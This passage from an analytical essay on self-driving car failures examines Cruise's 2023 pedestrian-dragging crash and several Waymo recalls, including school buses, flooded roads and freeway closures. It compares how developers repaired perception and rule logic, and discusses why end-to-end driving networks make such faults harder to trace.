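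Cruise updated the subsystem and said the new version would have kept the car still. The same subsystem diagnosed the impact and chose the response, and Cruise did not disclose which function it had changed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the repair was to the diagnosis or the response. Cruise's description of the defect is also open to doubt, because it referred to a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but by Koopman's account she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her.

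Cruise's recall, the only repair on record, addressed the car's behaviour after the collision but not the acceleration or the lost track. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation because the recall addressed behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations.

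### Waymo's towed pickup and utility pole

On 11 December 2023 two driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Waymo gave no information in the report's field for the cause and described the repair only as new software.

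In a statement carried by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The software may have relied on which way the pickup was pointing, or on an assumption that a towed vehicle follows its tow truck, and given too little weight to the pickup's observed movement. ATG's lane goal had a similar effect in Tempe. But the statement is equally consistent with a badly trained predictor, and the record supports only the conclusion that the prediction was wrong.

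The utility pole is easier to analyse. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
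3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

Waymo did not define the damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car does not have to swerve for a plastic bag. If so, the software detected and located the pole, but the score was wrong, and a planning rule let the car drive at objects with low scores. Waymo has not made public whether the score came from a trained model.

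The map was also at fault. Waymo's repairs included changes to make it meet the company's own specifications near poles, which implies that it had not met them before. A map is neither a learned component nor a rule, so a log with only those two categories could not record a map error. Waymo also improved the software's response to poles. Either repair alone might have prevented the crash in that alley, since the four conditions had to coincide.

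### A rule that became dangerous after an update

The best-documented case of a rule making an output dangerous is Waymo's school-bus recall. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its software also had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had been in place for some time without making cars drive past stopped school buses. Then a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

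The conclusion that the car was in the way may have been correct in some of these encounters, but it was dangerous because it took priority over staying still for the bus. Waymo changed that priority and made other unspecified improvements around school buses, but it did not report reverting the new prediction method. So a change in prediction triggered the fault, but the stated repair was to the rule that received the prediction. A hazard log entry that named only the trigger would have sent the problem to the wrong team. As with ATG's hold, the log should mark the rule for review whenever the component that feeds it changes.

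Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's repair was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

At least one of the later incidents had a different mechanism. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The error came from a person, and the system's rules let that one wrong answer release the car. Changing the priority between buses and traffic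 flow could not have prevented this. The NTSB has not published what the software had detected, though the prompt suggests that it was unsure.

### Floods and freeway closures

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. This is the clearest later example of an unsafe response to usable perception output, like the response to the "bicycle" in the car's lane in Tempe. While engineers worked on a final fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding, but changed neither the detection nor the response.

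In the freeway case, Waymo did not separate perception errors from system design. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the cars' entry into construction zones to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". On 18 May 2026 seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The "and/or" may be accurate, since different cars may have failed in different ways, but Waymo did not publish a breakdown by event. It improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The last change is the kind of rule that ATG lacked for objects it classed as "other".

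By the end of June every car had the new software. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, after three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. Waymo noted that nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that the company later filed another recall over closed lanes, with the remedy still in development. Without a timeline for the November incidents, we cannot tell whether the cars still failed to recognise closures or recognised them and drove in anyway.

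### The repairs compared with Tempe

| Failure | Output | What used it | Published repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong, unstable label | Rules on history, goals and braking | Six changes to rules and settings, plus unspecified others |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | "Side impact" | Choice to pull over | New version of the subsystem that did both |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong predicted motion | Not public | New software, no details |
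| Utility pole, 2024 | Low damage score | Probably a rule on what to avoid | Software and map |
| School buses, 2025 | "Impeding a priority vehicle" | Priority over staying still | Priority changed |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Possible deep water | Rule to slow but not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway closures, 2026 | Closure missed, or recognised and outranked | Priority among hazards | Recognition, priorities, speed and operations |

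Where the developer gave details, the repair usually included the logic around an output, as it did after the Tempe crash. This is weak evidence about where the faults lay, because none of the six recall reports mentions machine learning, and a retrained model would appear in them only as "new software". Rules are also quicker to change than models. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and began installing it six days later.

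### When one network does the driving

In all these cases, one part of the system passes another a named output, such as a label or a type of collision. Some developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, instead train a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path, an approach known as end-to-end driving. In the simplest version, the network learns to imitate recorded human driving, and training adjusts the whole network at once when its path differs from the human's. Its intermediate outputs are only arrays of numbers to which no engineer has assigned a meaning.

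A network like this could not have had ATG's history rule, because it has no labels that could change and trigger the rule. It could still have driven into Elaine Herzberg, for instance if its training recordings contained few people walking bicycles across a road at night. An analyst would then have the sensor data and a path that ran through her, with nothing to inspect in between. The analyst could not calculate what the car would have done with a steady "pedestrian" label, because there would be nowhere to insert the label. Ranney's game-engine simulations would not work either, because they skipped perception, so engineers would have to simulate the raw sensor readings.

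Developers can recover some of this by training the network to produce a list of labelled objects alongside the path. The list helps with debugging, but even a correct one does not prove that the network used it to choose the path. A better test is to alter the recording, for example by removing the bicycle, and run the network again. If the path changes, the bicycle affected it, but the result does not show which stage needs repair or which team should do it.

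Engineers still make design choices, but many of these are made in training, such as which drives to include and how heavily to penalise a near miss. These choices are harder to trace to a particular failure than a one-second hold. If Waymo's school-bus fault had arisen in a single network after retraining, Waymo could have measured that the new version passed more buses than the old one, but it could not have identified a priority that had become unsafe. It would have had to train the network further or add a rule outside it.

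An analyst can still separate the network's contribution from that of rules outside it. Braking limits, for example, apply to the requested path no matter what produced it. If a perfect network had requested a full stop in Tempe 1.5 seconds before impact, a car braking within ATG's limits would still have hit Herzberg at nearly 30 mph. An analyst could calculate that from the path and the limits alone.

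Operating rules are equally visible. Waymo's flood restrictions and California's freeway ban apply in the same way whatever kind of software a car uses. The same is true of rules on how many people sit in a test car or what a remote worker may authorise.

An analyst can also separate out the contribution of an outer safety check, which compares the planned path with nearby obstacles and can override it, if the check has its own inputs and log. Cruise's check for occupied space braked for a pedestrian whom the rest of the software had mostly lost track of, but it predicted the collision too late to prevent it. A check that takes its list of obstacles from the driving network would repeat that network's mistakes, and the analyst would again be unable to separate the two contributions.
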